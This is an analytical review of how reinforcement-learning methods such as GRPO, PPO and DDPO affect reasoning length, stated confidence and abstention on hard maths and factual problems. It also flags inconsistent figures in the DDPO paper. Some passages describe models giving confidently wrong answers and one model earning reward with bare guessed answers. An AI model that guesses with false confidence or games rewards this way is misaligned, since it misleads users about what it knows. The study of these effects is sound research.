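These results don't show that models commit early in their short answers, because a model can settle on an answer at once and then write thousands of tokens to justify it. The closest link between short answers and early commitment comes from a set of Countdown checkpoints at which training had led the model to skip its reasoning entirely. When told to write out its reasoning, one such model solved 59 of 100 puzzles, compared with 98 for a model that had kept reasoning.

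### Signs of giving up

People often fail by stopping early. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared people and six open reasoning models on the same tasks. On a set of visual puzzles, people's successful attempts took about 27% longer than failed attempts at the same puzzle. The models' failed traces were longer than their successful ones. At equal length, the wrong traces also contained about 0.43 more hedging phrases, such as "wait" and "hmm", per 1,000 characters. The models seem to have expressed more doubt when they failed.

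The data include only one attempt per model on each puzzle, so the comparison is between different models on the same puzzle and can't identify problems that a model never solves. On a relational reasoning task, the direction of the models' result depended on the analysis.

None of these studies breaks down stated confidence or early commitment by answer length on problems the model never solved. Su and colleagues' perplexity curves come closest, but they average short and long failures together. A direct test would record the length, stated confidence and early trial answers for each wrong answer on problems with solve rates of 0 and 0.2, then check whether the short failures at 0 are the confident ones.

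### Rewards that never punish a guess

Ordinary correctness rewards give a model no incentive to express doubt. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or no answer earns 0. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p on average, so guessing is never worse than declining to answer, however small p is. If a wrong answer loses c points instead, guessing beats declining on average only when p is greater than c/(1 + c), which is one half when c is 1. Neither scheme rewards a short guess more than a long one, so this incentive explains confident guessing better than it explains brevity.

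Damani and colleagues, in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), score the model's stated confidence q as well as its answer. In the form given by *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the reward is

$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one −q². The average reward is highest when q equals the true probability p, and it is then p². With a 30% chance of being right, a model that claims 90% averages −0.27, and one that claims 30% averages +0.09.

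Because p² rises with p, the model still does best by giving its most promising answer. A logarithmic penalty also rewards honest confidence, but it has no upper limit, and it can make an honest attempt at a hard problem worth less than a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero. Damani and colleagues saw this in a toy task. With the logarithmic penalty, the model gave an invalid answer almost every time, so its accuracy was 0 and its ECE was 0.00. With the squared penalty, its accuracy was 34.4% and its ECE was 0.02.

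The squared penalty also provides a signal on unsolved problems, where correctness alone gives every rollout in the group the same reward. A wrong answer with a stated confidence of 90% gets −0.81 and one with 20% gets −0.04, so training favours the lower confidence. But declining to answer gets 0, and a guess whose stated confidence matches its chance of being correct gets at least that on average, so the reward teaches models to report doubt rather than to abstain. *CALIBER* trains confidence both before and after reasoning, and reports better calibration with little loss of accuracy.

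### Declining to answer after reasoning training

Zeng and colleagues counted how often models declined to answer questions from two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and FreshQA:

| Model family | Conventional | Distilled for reasoning | After reinforcement learning for reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 480 | – | 81 |

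The extra attempts were mostly wrong. On questions that the conventional 14-billion-parameter model declined and the distilled one attempted, the distilled model was right 2.4% of the time with an ECE of 0.718, which implies an average stated confidence of roughly 74%. DeepSeek-R1 did better on the questions that only it attempted. It was right 11.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.371.

This is the clearest evidence here of misplaced confidence on questions that models can't answer, though it concerns factual recall, not mathematics. It also weakens one of the predictions above, because these models evidently lacked the knowledge and still claimed to be fairly sure. High stated confidence therefore doesn't rule out missing knowledge as the reason for a short answer.

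In the Qwen models, nearly all of the drop had appeared after distillation, before reinforcement learning, so the correctness reward is not the obvious cause. The distilled models were also built from base versions, so they may have missed the training that taught the conventional models to say "I don't know". Zeng and colleagues cite an earlier result in the opposite direction, in which OpenAI's o1 declined to answer more often than the conventional GPT-4o and was better calibrated.

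Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, also found that the effect depends on how the model was trained. Models trained with both fine-tuning on reasoning traces and reinforcement learning became more accurate on factual questions. For example, DeepSeek-R1 scored 28.5% on SimpleQA, against 23.8% for V3. Most models trained with only one of the two steps lost accuracy, and their output probabilities no longer tracked how often they were right. Su and colleagues' distilled model was only fine-tuned, yet its perplexity still rose with difficulty on both problem sets, so poor calibration on facts may not carry over to mathematics.

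## How reinforcement learning could produce the two patterns

Xia and colleagues hold that short attempts keep a model from exploring hard problems. Combined with the way GRPO computes its updates, this gives a loop that could sustain itself:

1. A model meets a problem beyond its ability and stops early.
2. Its short attempts try few approaches, and none reaches the right answer.
3. Every rollout earns the same reward, so training gets no signal from the problem.
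4. The model doesn't improve on the problem, and its next attempts are just as short.

Step 3 follows from the GRPO formula. The other steps are claims about how models behave, and they need evidence of their own.

### Groups with equal rewards

If k of the N rollouts in a GRPO group are right (reward 1) and the rest are wrong (reward 0), the mean reward is k/N and the standard deviation is √(k(N − k))/N. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, substitute these values into the advantage formula and get

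$$A_{\text{right}} = \sqrt{\frac{N-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{N-k}}$$

If one of the ten rollouts is right, its advantage is +3 and each wrong rollout has an advantage of −1/3. If none is right, every advantage is −√(0/10), which is zero. If all ten are right, every advantage is also zero. Strictly, the original formula gives 0/0 in the last two cases, because the standard deviation is zero too. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *SCOPE-RL* that standard software sets the advantage to zero by convention.

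Tang, Huang and colleagues (2025) extend this to the update in *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice*. If we ignore the method's two other terms, the update is a sum over tokens, with each token's contribution multiplied by its rollout's advantage. When all the advantages are zero, the sum is also zero. Tang and colleagues call the result "exploration stagnation".

By the same arithmetic, training doesn't discourage redundant reasoning on easy problems. Suppose a model adds 2 and 3 correctly ten times, using 40 tokens once and 900 tokens each of the other nine times. All ten rollouts get an advantage of zero, so training doesn't favour the short one. In the *SCOPE-RL* experiments, ordinary GRPO training on one problem set raised the average output of an 8-billion-parameter model from 5,727 tokens to 6,936. A judging model classed 54.8% of the steps as useful before training and 56.8% after,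 and the rest as redundant, mechanical or mistaken.

### What the zero advantage leaves open

The derivation shows that short failures can persist when correctness is the only reward, but the lack of signal may be temporary. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, about 10% of groups of ten answers will include at least one right answer. When exactly one is right, it gets an advantage of +3. Training on other problems also changes the model, so it may become able to solve a problem that never gave it any signal.

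The derivation doesn't show that reinforcement learning created the short answers. Su and colleagues' distilled model was trained on reasoning traces, without reinforcement learning, yet its length curve on MATH bends. Its own training had no all-wrong groups that could have caused this pattern, though it may have come from DeepSeek-R1, which generated the traces.

A zero advantage also doesn't show that short answers are the obstacle, since ten failures of 12,000 tokens get the same zero advantage as ten failures of 2,000. Tang and colleagues treat some all-wrong groups as cases of excessive length. If the token cap cut off every rollout, their method retries the problem with a prompt to think concisely. If some rollouts finished, the new prompt lists the wrong answers so far, with an instruction to avoid them.

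### Why PPO may lengthen wrong answers

Fatemi and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning makes wrong answers longer, which is the opposite of what the loop requires. They mainly study Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method in which a second network, the value network, predicts the final reward from each partial answer. The reward comes at the last token, and a setting called λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much it counts for earlier tokens. Its weight is 1 at the last token, λ at the one before, λ² at the one before that, and so on.

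When λ is below 1, these weights add up to about 1/(1 − λ) for any long answer. PPO software usually averages over the T tokens of the answer, so the average loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is roughly proportional to

$$-\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

where R is the final reward minus the value network's last prediction. The theorem also has an error term for changes in the value network's predictions along the answer.

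With λ = 0.95 and R = −0.5, the expression equals 10/T. The loss is 0.005 for a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens and 0.00125 for one of 8,000, so the longer wrong answer has the lower loss. When R is positive, the loss is negative, and shorter right answers have lower loss. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours longer answers under negative rewards and shorter ones under positive rewards.

This step is less certain than the algebra, because an update changes the probabilities of tokens in answers the model has already written and can't reduce the loss by simply picking a longer answer. The position of the penalty gives a more direct reason to expect longer answers. At λ = 0.95, a token 100 places from the end carries less than 1% of the last token's weight, so a negative reward mostly discourages the final tokens, including the one that ends the answer.

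The pressure also depends on the value network. If the network learned to predict −0.5 for a problem on which every attempt earns −0.5, R would be zero and the pressure would disappear. Fatemi and colleagues argue that the network doesn't fully learn this, because a penalty keeps its predictions near its earlier ones, which start close to zero.

Fatemi and colleagues tested the theory by training the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation with PPO on four olympiad problems it had failed to solve even with extensive sampling. Its attempts earned a reward of −0.5 throughout training, while its answers grew longer and the loss fell as they grew. The link between loss and length adds little, because the formula makes the loss fall whenever answers get longer, whatever the reason, though Fatemi and colleagues call it direct evidence that reducing the loss drives length. The growth itself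 is more informative, since it happened while the model was receiving only negative rewards. The extra length evidently didn't help the model solve the problems.

They also trained on three sets of four AIME problems with average solve rates of 0.16, 0.25 and 0.375, and answers got shorter as accuracy improved under both PPO and GRPO. If these small experiments are typical, PPO training should make answers longest on the problems a model never solves, and the curve should not bend.

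The theory doesn't cover every form of PPO. With λ = 1, every token gets the full reward, so the average no longer depends on length, and errors in the value network build up over long answers. In a run with this setting on four olympiad problems, the value network's training targets began to grow exponentially around step 100, although the reward never changed. The theorem also assumes a nonzero reward, so it doesn't directly apply when a wrong answer gets a reward of 0.

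### Dividing by answer length in GRPO

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out a different reason GRPO can favour long wrong answers. The method averages over the tokens of each rollout before it averages over rollouts, so each token carries the rollout's advantage divided by its length. An advantage of −0.5 works out to −0.00025 per token over 2,000 tokens and −0.0000625 over 8,000, so training discourages each token of the longer wrong answer only a quarter as strongly. Among right answers, the same division favours short ones, because each of their tokens gets more encouragement.

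Liu and colleagues propose a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, which drops both this division and the division by the standard deviation. In their experiments, it stopped wrong answers from growing steadily longer. They suggest that the bias may partly explain the growth in length during DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, which many people took as a sign of better reasoning.

Dividing by length matters at the token where long and short answers diverge. Fatemi and colleagues object that a longer answer also has more tokens to add up, and they are right that the total is −0.5 in both cases. But if one opening token leads to failures of 2,000 tokens and another, equally likely, leads to failures of 8,000, training pushes the first down four times as hard, so the model shifts towards the second. Fatemi and colleagues derive a similar result for right answers, where the opening token of the shorter answer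 usually gets the stronger upward push.

They also prove that a negative advantage makes the model less likely to stop where a wrong answer stopped. But the proof holds the earlier tokens fixed. In a real update those tokens also become less likely, and some of the probability they lose goes to stopping sooner, so the net effect on length is unclear.

Dividing by length has no direct effect on a group of answers that are all wrong, because zero divided by any length is still zero. It can lengthen answers to unsolved problems only indirectly, through habits the model learns from problems it sometimes solves.

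The effect on average length may be small. In Xia and colleagues' experiments, a 14-billion-parameter model averaged 6,324 tokens after GRPO and 6,528 after Dr. GRPO. These averages include both right and wrong answers. The correction should shorten wrong answers but also remove an incentive to keep right answers short, so the two effects may cancel out. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training only on right answers with training only on wrong ones, and found the same performance trends with and without the length bias.

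The name GRPO also covers several variants. Tang and colleagues divide by the total number of tokens in the group, so each token has the same weight whether its rollout is long or short. Xia and colleagues' formula doesn't divide by length, though it may simplify what their software does.

The table gives the expected effect of each method on length when training rewards only correctness. It leaves out the penalty that many GRPO runs add for moving away from the original model.

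| Method | All rollouts wrong | Some right, some wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, λ below 1, negative reward for wrong answers | Longer answers | Longer wrong answers, shorter right ones |
| PPO, λ = 1 | No clear preference, noisy training | No clear preference, noisy training |
| GRPO with division by length | No signal | Longer wrong answers, shorter right ones |
| Dr. GRPO | No signal | No preference from the division |

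### Other routes to short answers

The omitted penalty, called the KL term, normally has a minor effect, but it is the only term left in the loss when every answer in a group is wrong. Fatemi and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems, using GRPO with a KL term, and report that its answers quickly shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. The caption of their plot refers to minimum length, so the average may have fallen less.

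One proposed explanation is that shorter answers incur a smaller penalty. This can't be the whole reason, because a model that hasn't changed yet incurs no penalty, and the penalty should pull it back if it starts to drift. Still, the model in the experiment gave very short answers to unsolved problems, with no evidence that it had become more confident.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) supports the first part of this explanation. It describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on 190 problems that the model had either always solved or never solved in 512 attempts. The advantages vanished and the KL term dominated the update. It is uncertain how much this matters for the bend, because Xia and colleagues include a KL term but don't state its weight, and Liu and colleagues omit the term.

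The same paper describes how a lucky guess made answers shorter. On a hard geometry problem, the model sometimes wrote only the final answer, 40, with no reasoning, and earned the full reward because the answer was right. A single success in a group of eight responses gets an advantage of √7, or about +2.6, so a rare correct guess is strongly reinforced. After 58 training steps on this one problem, the average response length had fallen from 511 tokens to 46, and accuracy on MATH-500 had dropped from 65.0% to 48.4%.

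Training on one problem exaggerates the effect, and a large training set would dilute it. But the case shows how a reward for guessing can produce short answers on hard problems. This cause would need a different remedy than misplaced confidence would. Longer answers might help by making bare guesses less common, and checking the reasoning might also help.

### Whether the average length should equal the best length

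Xia and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to adjust length. They assume that each question has a best answer length, and that accuracy as a function of length, f(l), is concave with a single peak at l*. A concave curve has a slope that never increases from left to right. Two lemmas follow in their paper:

- Expected accuracy is highest when the average length μ equals l*.
- When μ equals l*, expected accuracy is highest when the spread of lengths is smallest.

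The proof of the first lemma uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a concave function is never greater than the function at the average, so E[f(l)] ≤ f(μ). If μ differs from l*, f(μ) is below the peak, and so is expected accuracy. If every answer has length l*, expected accuracy reaches the peak.

This proves that perfect accuracy control requires every answer to have the best length, but not that μ = l* is the best choice when lengths vary, as they do for any model that samples its answers. Suppose accuracy peaks at 0.8 for answers of 4,000 tokens. It falls by 0.2 for every thousand tokens below that and by 0.05 for every thousand above. Suppose also that half the answers are 2,000 tokens shorter than average and half are 2,000 tokens longer.

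| Average length | Accuracy of shorter half | Accuracy of longer half | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 5,000 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.625 |
| 6,000 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 7,000 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

The best average is 6,000 tokens, 1.5 times the best length, l*. Stopping too soon is worse than continuing too long, so a longer average is safer. If the reverse were true, for example because many answers were close to the token cap, the best average would be below l*.

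The second lemma also holds only in the limit, where the spread is zero. If half the answers are exactly 4,000 tokens long, a quarter are 1,000 and a quarter are 7,000, the average is still 4,000. The standard deviation rises from 2,000 to about 2,120, yet accuracy rises from 0.55 to 0.61. A smaller spread will often help in practice, but the variance alone doesn't determine accuracy.

A more serious problem is the assumption that length itself determines accuracy. Xia and colleagues sampled 200 answers per question from a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model, sorted them by length and measured accuracy in each band. Accuracy peaked at an intermediate length on both an easier and a harder set of competition problems. But the researchers didn't control the length of each answer, and an answer may be long because the attempt was already going badly. Making a short answer longer might not make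 it as accurate as answers that were naturally long.

The lemmas also don't apply to unsolved problems. If every sampled answer is wrong, measured accuracy is zero at every length, so the curve has no peak. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that such problems have no reference length. The argument for giving them longer answers therefore depends on the value of exploration, which the lemmas don't address.

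### Theories of the best length

Wu and colleagues' *When More Is Less* (2025) gives a fuller theory of why a best length exists. In the simple version that Guo and colleagues quote, a model of capability M splits a task of difficulty T into N steps, and the chance of an error at each step is T/(NM). Adding steps makes each one easier but gives errors more chances to accumulate.

The chance of getting every step right peaks only if each step carries some risk of error that doesn't shrink as the steps get smaller, such as a copying mistake. Without that risk, the value of the quoted formula, (1 − T/(NM))^N, keeps rising as N grows. If the risk is 2% and T/M = 1, the chance is 24% with 2 steps, 30% with 6 and 24% with 20. The best number of steps is proportional to T/M, so it doubles if the task is twice as difficult and halves if the model is twice as capable.

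This gives some support to Xia and colleagues, since harder problems should get longer answers and a drop in length at a solve rate of zero would depart from the best length. But it gives much less reason to expect that longer answers would solve those problems. With T/M = 8, the best number of steps is about 45, which gives a 6 in 100,000 chance of success. Half as many steps gives about 3 in 100,000, so ten rollouts would almost certainly all fail at either length.

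Other papers report broadly similar results. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) reports that the best reasoning length for a 7-billion-parameter model rose steadily from GSM8K through the five levels of MATH, and that more capable models converged on shorter reasoning. *Critical Thinking* (2025) finds that accuracy peaks at a certain reasoning length across a range of models and ten logic and tracking tasks.

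*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) also predicts that the best reasoning length gets shorter as models become more capable. But on the most difficult AIME problems, it finds no clear best length, and longer reasoning could lower accuracy.

Guo and colleagues argue that a poor choice of length is not the main cause of errors on state-tracking puzzles. In their account, the risk of error grows along the trace, whereas the simple version of Wu and colleagues' theory keeps it the same at every step. Guo and colleagues reasoned that if a poor choice of length were the main problem, fine-tuning on traces of the best length should raise accuracy by at least 5 points, but the gain was only 0.9 points. They chose the 5-point threshold themselves, and Wu and colleagues' theory does not predict it, but the small gain suggests that length was not the main obstacle on these puzzles.

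## A training method built on the overconfidence account

Xia and colleagues built a training method, Difficulty-Differentiated Policy Optimization (DDPO), on their overconfidence account. It changes the GRPO reward to favor longer answers on problems the model rarely or never solves and shorter answers on the rest. In their experiments, DDPO made models slightly more accurate than ordinary GRPO did, usually with shorter answers. But answers also got shorter on the hardest benchmarks, where they should be longer according to the account.

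### The length reward

GRPO already samples ten rollouts per problem, so DDPO can calculate the solve rate at no extra cost. It compares that rate with a threshold θ, which Xia and colleagues set at 0.2 or 0.4 in their main experiments. Below the threshold, longer answers earn a bonus, and above it they incur a penalty. Both depend on

$$z_i = \frac{L_i - \mu}{L_{\max}}$$

where L_i is the length of the answer, L_max is the token cap and μ is a reference length. For μ, the method takes the average length of correct answers to problems in the same training batch with the same solve rate. This average stands in for the best length in the paper's lemmas.

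Suppose correct answers to problems with a solve rate of 0.8 average 3,000 tokens, and the cap is 12,800. An answer of 4,280 tokens exceeds the average by 1,280, a tenth of the cap, so z is 0.1. The answer loses 0.1α points, where the coefficient α depends on the problem's difficulty. An answer of 1,720 tokens gains the same amount. On a problem with a solve rate below the threshold, the longer answer would gain points and the shorter one would lose them.

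DDPO also has a lower bound, to keep answers from becoming too short, and an upper bound, to keep them from running into the token cap.

An unsolved problem has no correct answers to average, so DDPO drops the reference and uses z = L_i/L_max. The bonus then grows with length. Xia and colleagues chose this to encourage as much exploration as possible.

### A group of four wrong answers

Suppose a model gives four wrong answers to a problem, with lengths of 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. Ordinary GRPO would give all four an advantage of zero. With DDPO, a coefficient of 1 and a cap of 12,800, they get different rewards:

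| Answer length | Reward | Difference from mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.156 | −0.234 | −1.34 |
| 4,000 | 0.313 | −0.078 | −0.45 |
| 6,000 | 0.469 | +0.078 | +0.45 |
| 8,000 | 0.625 | +0.234 | +1.34 |

The standard deviation of the rewards is 0.175, so training favours the two longer wrong answers over the two shorter ones. DDPO therefore supplies a signal on unsolved problems, but one based only on length.

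The difficulty coefficient has no effect on this group. It multiplies every reward, and therefore the standard deviation too:

$$\frac{\alpha L_i/L_{\max} - \alpha \bar{L}/L_{\max}}{\alpha \, \text{std}(L)/L_{\max}} = \frac{L_i - \bar{L}}{\text{std}(L)}$$

where L̄ is the average length in the group. Both α and the cap cancel, so even a tiny bonus produces a full-strength update. For comparison, a group with two right and two wrong answers gets advantages of +1 and −1 from correctness.

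The size of the length differences also cancels. Wrong answers of 7,000, 7,010, 7,020 and 7,030 tokens would get the same four advantages as in the table, although a difference of 30 tokens can hardly matter to exploration.

*ExpThink* (2026) describes a broader version of this problem. The standard deviation of correctness rewards is small both when a model almost never solves a problem and when it almost always does, so a difficulty signal in the reward can disappear before it reaches the update. *ExpThink*'s method divides by the number of correct rollouts instead of the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO, which omits the division by the standard deviation, would also preserve DDPO's coefficient. In the example, Dr. GRPO would give the 8,000-token answer an advantage of 0.234α.

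The same arithmetic lets DDPO penalize redundant reasoning even when every answer is correct. For the ten correct answers to 2 + 3 described earlier, DDPO's penalty would assign +3 to the 40-token answer and −1/3 to each 900-token answer, unless the lower bound ruled out such a short answer.

On unsolved problems, the bonus rewards added length whether the model tries a new approach or repeats an old one. He and colleagues trained models with a plain length bonus of the same form and found that later growth in length tended to come with more repetition.

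### How other length rewards treat failures

Xia and colleagues compare DDPO with four other methods for controlling length. These differ widely in how they treat a group of wrong answers.

*L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) puts the desired length in the prompt ("Think for *n* tokens") and trains the model to match it. In L1-Exact, a right answer earns one point, and every answer, right or wrong, loses 0.0003 points for each token it runs over or under the target. A right answer that misses the target by more than 3,333 tokens therefore scores below a wrong answer that hits it. In L1-Max, the length is a limit, and wrong answers get zero. Xia and colleagues don't say which version they ran.

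*ShorterBetter* (Yi, Wang and Li, 2025) uses the length of the shortest correct answer in the group as its target and penalises any deviation from it. If no answer is correct, the target is the group's average length, which Yi and colleagues call a neutral baseline. This avoids pushing the average up or down, but it still discourages unusually long or short attempts.

*Thinking Fast and Right* (Su and Cardie, 2025) presents a method called A-DLP, which deducts points for every token in both right and wrong answers. The penalty per token rises when the model's accuracy is above a reference level and falls when it is below. In the paper's own run, the penalty reached zero after about 100 training steps. Until then, because rewards are divided by their standard deviation, even a very small penalty would have as strong an effect as a large one in a group where every answer is wrong.

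*GRPO-LEAD* (Zhang and Zuo, 2025) adjusts the reward for length only among right answers and gives every wrong answer −1, so a group with only wrong answers provides no signal. It also weights updates by difficulty after the normalisation, which therefore doesn't cancel the weights.

Applied to the four wrong answers above, the methods give these advantages:

| Method | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 6,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
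|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, GRPO-LEAD, L1-Max | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L1-Exact, 4,000 tokens requested | 0 | +1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |
| ShorterBetter | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| A-DLP, penalty above zero | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| DDPO | −1.34 | −0.45 | +0.45 | +1.34 |

DDPO and A-DLP push in exactly opposite directions. If short failures hold models back, A-DLP should do noticeably worse than GRPO on hard problems.

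A later method, *DARE* (2026), also rewards length on hard problems and penalizes it on easy ones. It applies the penalty only to correct answers, and it gives hard problems extra computation for exploration.

### Results on six benchmarks

Xia and colleagues started from Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned it on a set of reasoning examples called LIMO-v2, and then ran reinforcement learning on the DeepScaleR collection of mathematics problems. They tested each model with 16 answers per problem. These are the averages over five mathematics benchmarks and GPQA-Diamond, with the two AIME sets shown separately:

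| Method | Average accuracy | Average tokens | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 65.49% | 6,324 | 56.04% | 42.71% |
| L1 | 66.66% | 6,357 | 59.38% | 42.92% |
| ShorterBetter | 65.33% | 5,270 | 58.96% | 42.71% |
| A-DLP | 65.12% | 5,536 | 58.75% | 43.13% |
| GRPO-LEAD | 64.86% | 6,603 | 56.88% | 44.17% |
| DDPO (θ = 0.4) | 67.34% | 5,560 | 60.63% | 47.08% |

DDPO has the highest average accuracy, 1.85 points above GRPO. L1, which was not designed around overconfidence, is 1.17 points above GRPO. A-DLP scores higher than GRPO on both AIME sets, even though its penalty favours shorter wrong answers, at least early in training. This fits poorly with the overconfidence account. The comparison may not be fair to all the methods, since L1, ShorterBetter and A-DLP were developed on smaller models with caps of 4,000 to about 8,000 tokens, and rewards like theirs are sensitive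 to their settings.

About four fifths of DDPO's average accuracy gain comes from the 60 problems in the two AIME sets, which have 30 each. Accuracy rose by 4.59 points on AIME 2024 and 4.37 on AIME 2025, but by only 1.25 on AMC (an easier school competition), 0.57 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.31 on OlympiadBench. It fell by 0.02 on MATH-500. The AIME 2025 gain amounts to 21 more correct answers out of 480.

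Xia and colleagues also applied DDPO to smaller Qwen3 models and to other forms of GRPO, each time with a threshold of 0.2:

| Model and baseline | Accuracy without DDPO | Accuracy with DDPO | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, GRPO | 65.49% | 66.79% | −13% |
| Qwen3-14B, Dr. GRPO | 65.22% | 65.99% | −11% |
| Qwen3-14B, DAPO | 66.53% | 66.89% | +13% |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 68.55% | 69.20% | −19.5% |
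| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 66.54% | 68.03% | −20% |

The 4B and 8B models had no extra fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Xia and colleagues write that DDPO improves such models "more significantly". This is true of length but not consistently of accuracy, which rose only 0.65 points for the 8B model.

The paper reports no repeated training runs and no error ranges. The 16 answers per problem reduce noise in testing, but they don't measure how much a second training run would differ from the first. By contrast, *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a paper on a different training method, repeats training with several random selections of data and gives 95% intervals that account for variation between runs as well as between problems.

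The evidence that the method raises accuracy is stronger than the evidence for the size of the gain. Average accuracy rose in all five comparisons that used the same threshold, by a mean of 0.9 points. A gain of about one point therefore seems a better estimate than 1.85, which comes from the best of four thresholds.

### Which parts of the method matter

To test the components, Xia and colleagues added them one at a time, with a threshold of 0.4:

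| Version of the length term | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Length divided by the maximum | 64.51% | 5,881 |
| Plus the difficulty coefficient | 65.02% | 5,692 |
| Plus the reference length | 65.47% | 5,968 |
| Plus the lower bound | 65.95% | 6,185 |
| Plus the upper bound | 67.34% | 5,560 |

The simplest version scores about a point lower than ordinary GRPO. Adding the coefficient and the reference length only brings accuracy back to GRPO's level. The lower bound then adds 0.48 points. The upper bound adds another 1.39, which is three quarters of the final advantage over GRPO.

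The overconfidence account doesn't predict this. The upper bound discourages very long answers, and adding it shortened the average by 625 tokens. On AIME 2025, accuracy rose from 44.58% to 47.08% while answers shortened from 9,042 tokens to 8,359. If the evaluation used the training cap of 12,800 tokens, a simple explanation is that fewer answers were cut off. The upper bound might also achieve less without the other components, but the paper doesn't test it alone.

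The threshold sweep gives a less orderly picture:

| Threshold | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 66.79% | 5,494 |
| 0.4 | 67.34% | 5,560 |
| 0.6 | 65.66% | 5,921 |
| 0.8 | 66.34% | 5,945 |

Xia and colleagues note that the two best thresholds match the part of the length curve where overconfidence appears. They argue that higher thresholds treat too many easy problems as hard. That may be so, but it doesn't explain why a threshold of 0.8 does better than 0.6. They also attribute the rise in AIME 2025 accuracy between 0.2 and 0.4 to a larger search space, although the average answer on that benchmark got 845 tokens shorter.

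The experiment closest to the account compares ways of rewarding length on unsolved problems. DDPO uses length alone, and the alternatives first subtract a reference length:

| Reference subtracted on unsolved problems | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (DDPO) | 66.79% | 5,494 |
| Correct answers at the most similar difficulty | 66.26% | 5,777 |
| All correct answers in the batch | 65.90% | 5,731 |
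| The problem's own wrong answers | 65.57% | 5,637 |

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so subtracting the same number from every answer's reward doesn't change the advantages. If 5,000 tokens are subtracted from each of the four lengths in the earlier example, the advantages are still −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. On unsolved problems, all four rows should therefore give the model the same training signal, unless the bounds apply differently in each. Xia and colleagues, however, say that subtracting an average restricts exploration and so lowers accuracy.

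If the bounds don't explain the 1.22-point gap between the best and worst rows, it is probably chance variation between training runs. The gap is almost as large as the 1.30-point gain over GRPO at the same threshold. The comparison also can't show that the bonus helps, because all four versions include it. The threshold sweep can't show this either, because it starts at 0.2 and never removes the bonus.

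### Shorter answers on harder benchmarks

Xia and colleagues write that DDPO shifts answers to easy tasks towards shorter lengths and answers to hard tasks towards longer ones. Their example of a hard task is AIME 2025, where answers averaged 8,359 tokens after DDPO and 9,569 after GRPO. On AIME 2024, the averages were 8,074 and 8,927. The 4B and 8B models also wrote shorter answers on both sets, by 14% to 19%.

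A benchmark average could hide longer answers to the problems the model never solves, because AIME 2025 also contains problems it often solves, and the penalty should shorten its answers to those. The paper's plots by solve rate show that after DDPO, answers get longer as the solve rate falls to zero. But this pattern could appear even if answers to the unsolved problems did not get longer. For example, if answers at a solve rate of 0.2 shrank from 9,000 tokens to 6,500 while those at 0 stayed at 7,000, the plots would no longer show overconfidence.

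In one comparison, Xia and colleagues added DDPO to DAPO, and answers on both AIME sets got longer. The average length rose from 7,805 tokens to 8,811 on AIME 2025 and from 6,402 to 7,777 on AIME 2024. Accuracy rose by 2.29 points on the 2025 set but fell by 2.08 on the 2024 set, so there was almost no net gain.

### Figures that don't agree

Several other statements in the paper conflict with its tables:

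- The text describes the 1.85-point gain as a gain over L1. In the table it is the gain over GRPO, and the gain over L1 is 0.68.
- GRPO's six benchmark lengths average 6,203 tokens, not the reported 6,324. The reduction at a threshold of 0.4 is therefore about 10%, not 12%.
- The paper reports that DDPO cut length by 28.81% on three further benchmarks. The individual rows imply about 10%. The reported GRPO average of 4,703 tokens is the average of only two of the three rows. Accuracy on these benchmarks barely changed, from 41.59% to 41.69%.
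- The main text gives DAPO an average accuracy of 65.87% and a gain of 0.74 points from DDPO. The full results in the appendix give 66.53% and a gain of 0.36. The appendix averages match their rows.
- The text claims an 11.5% accuracy gain over GRPO on AMC. GRPO already scores 89.84% there, so a gain that large would take the score above 100%.

These look like slips, and the first four don't affect the main accuracy table. But they all make DDPO look better than the detailed results do, so the rows are safer to rely on than the summaries.

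### What the gain shows about the account

Xia and colleagues give further evidence that DDPO helps with unsolved problems. Throughout training, DDPO had fewer validation problems with a solve rate of zero than GRPO, and more with a solve rate of one. They conclude that DDPO expanded exploration.

The count can fall even if the model solves only problems it could already solve occasionally. If its chance of solving a problem rises from 5% to 15%, the chance of ten failures in a row drops from 60% to 20%. The rise at the other end, where the bonus doesn't apply, also suggests that the model improved fairly generally.

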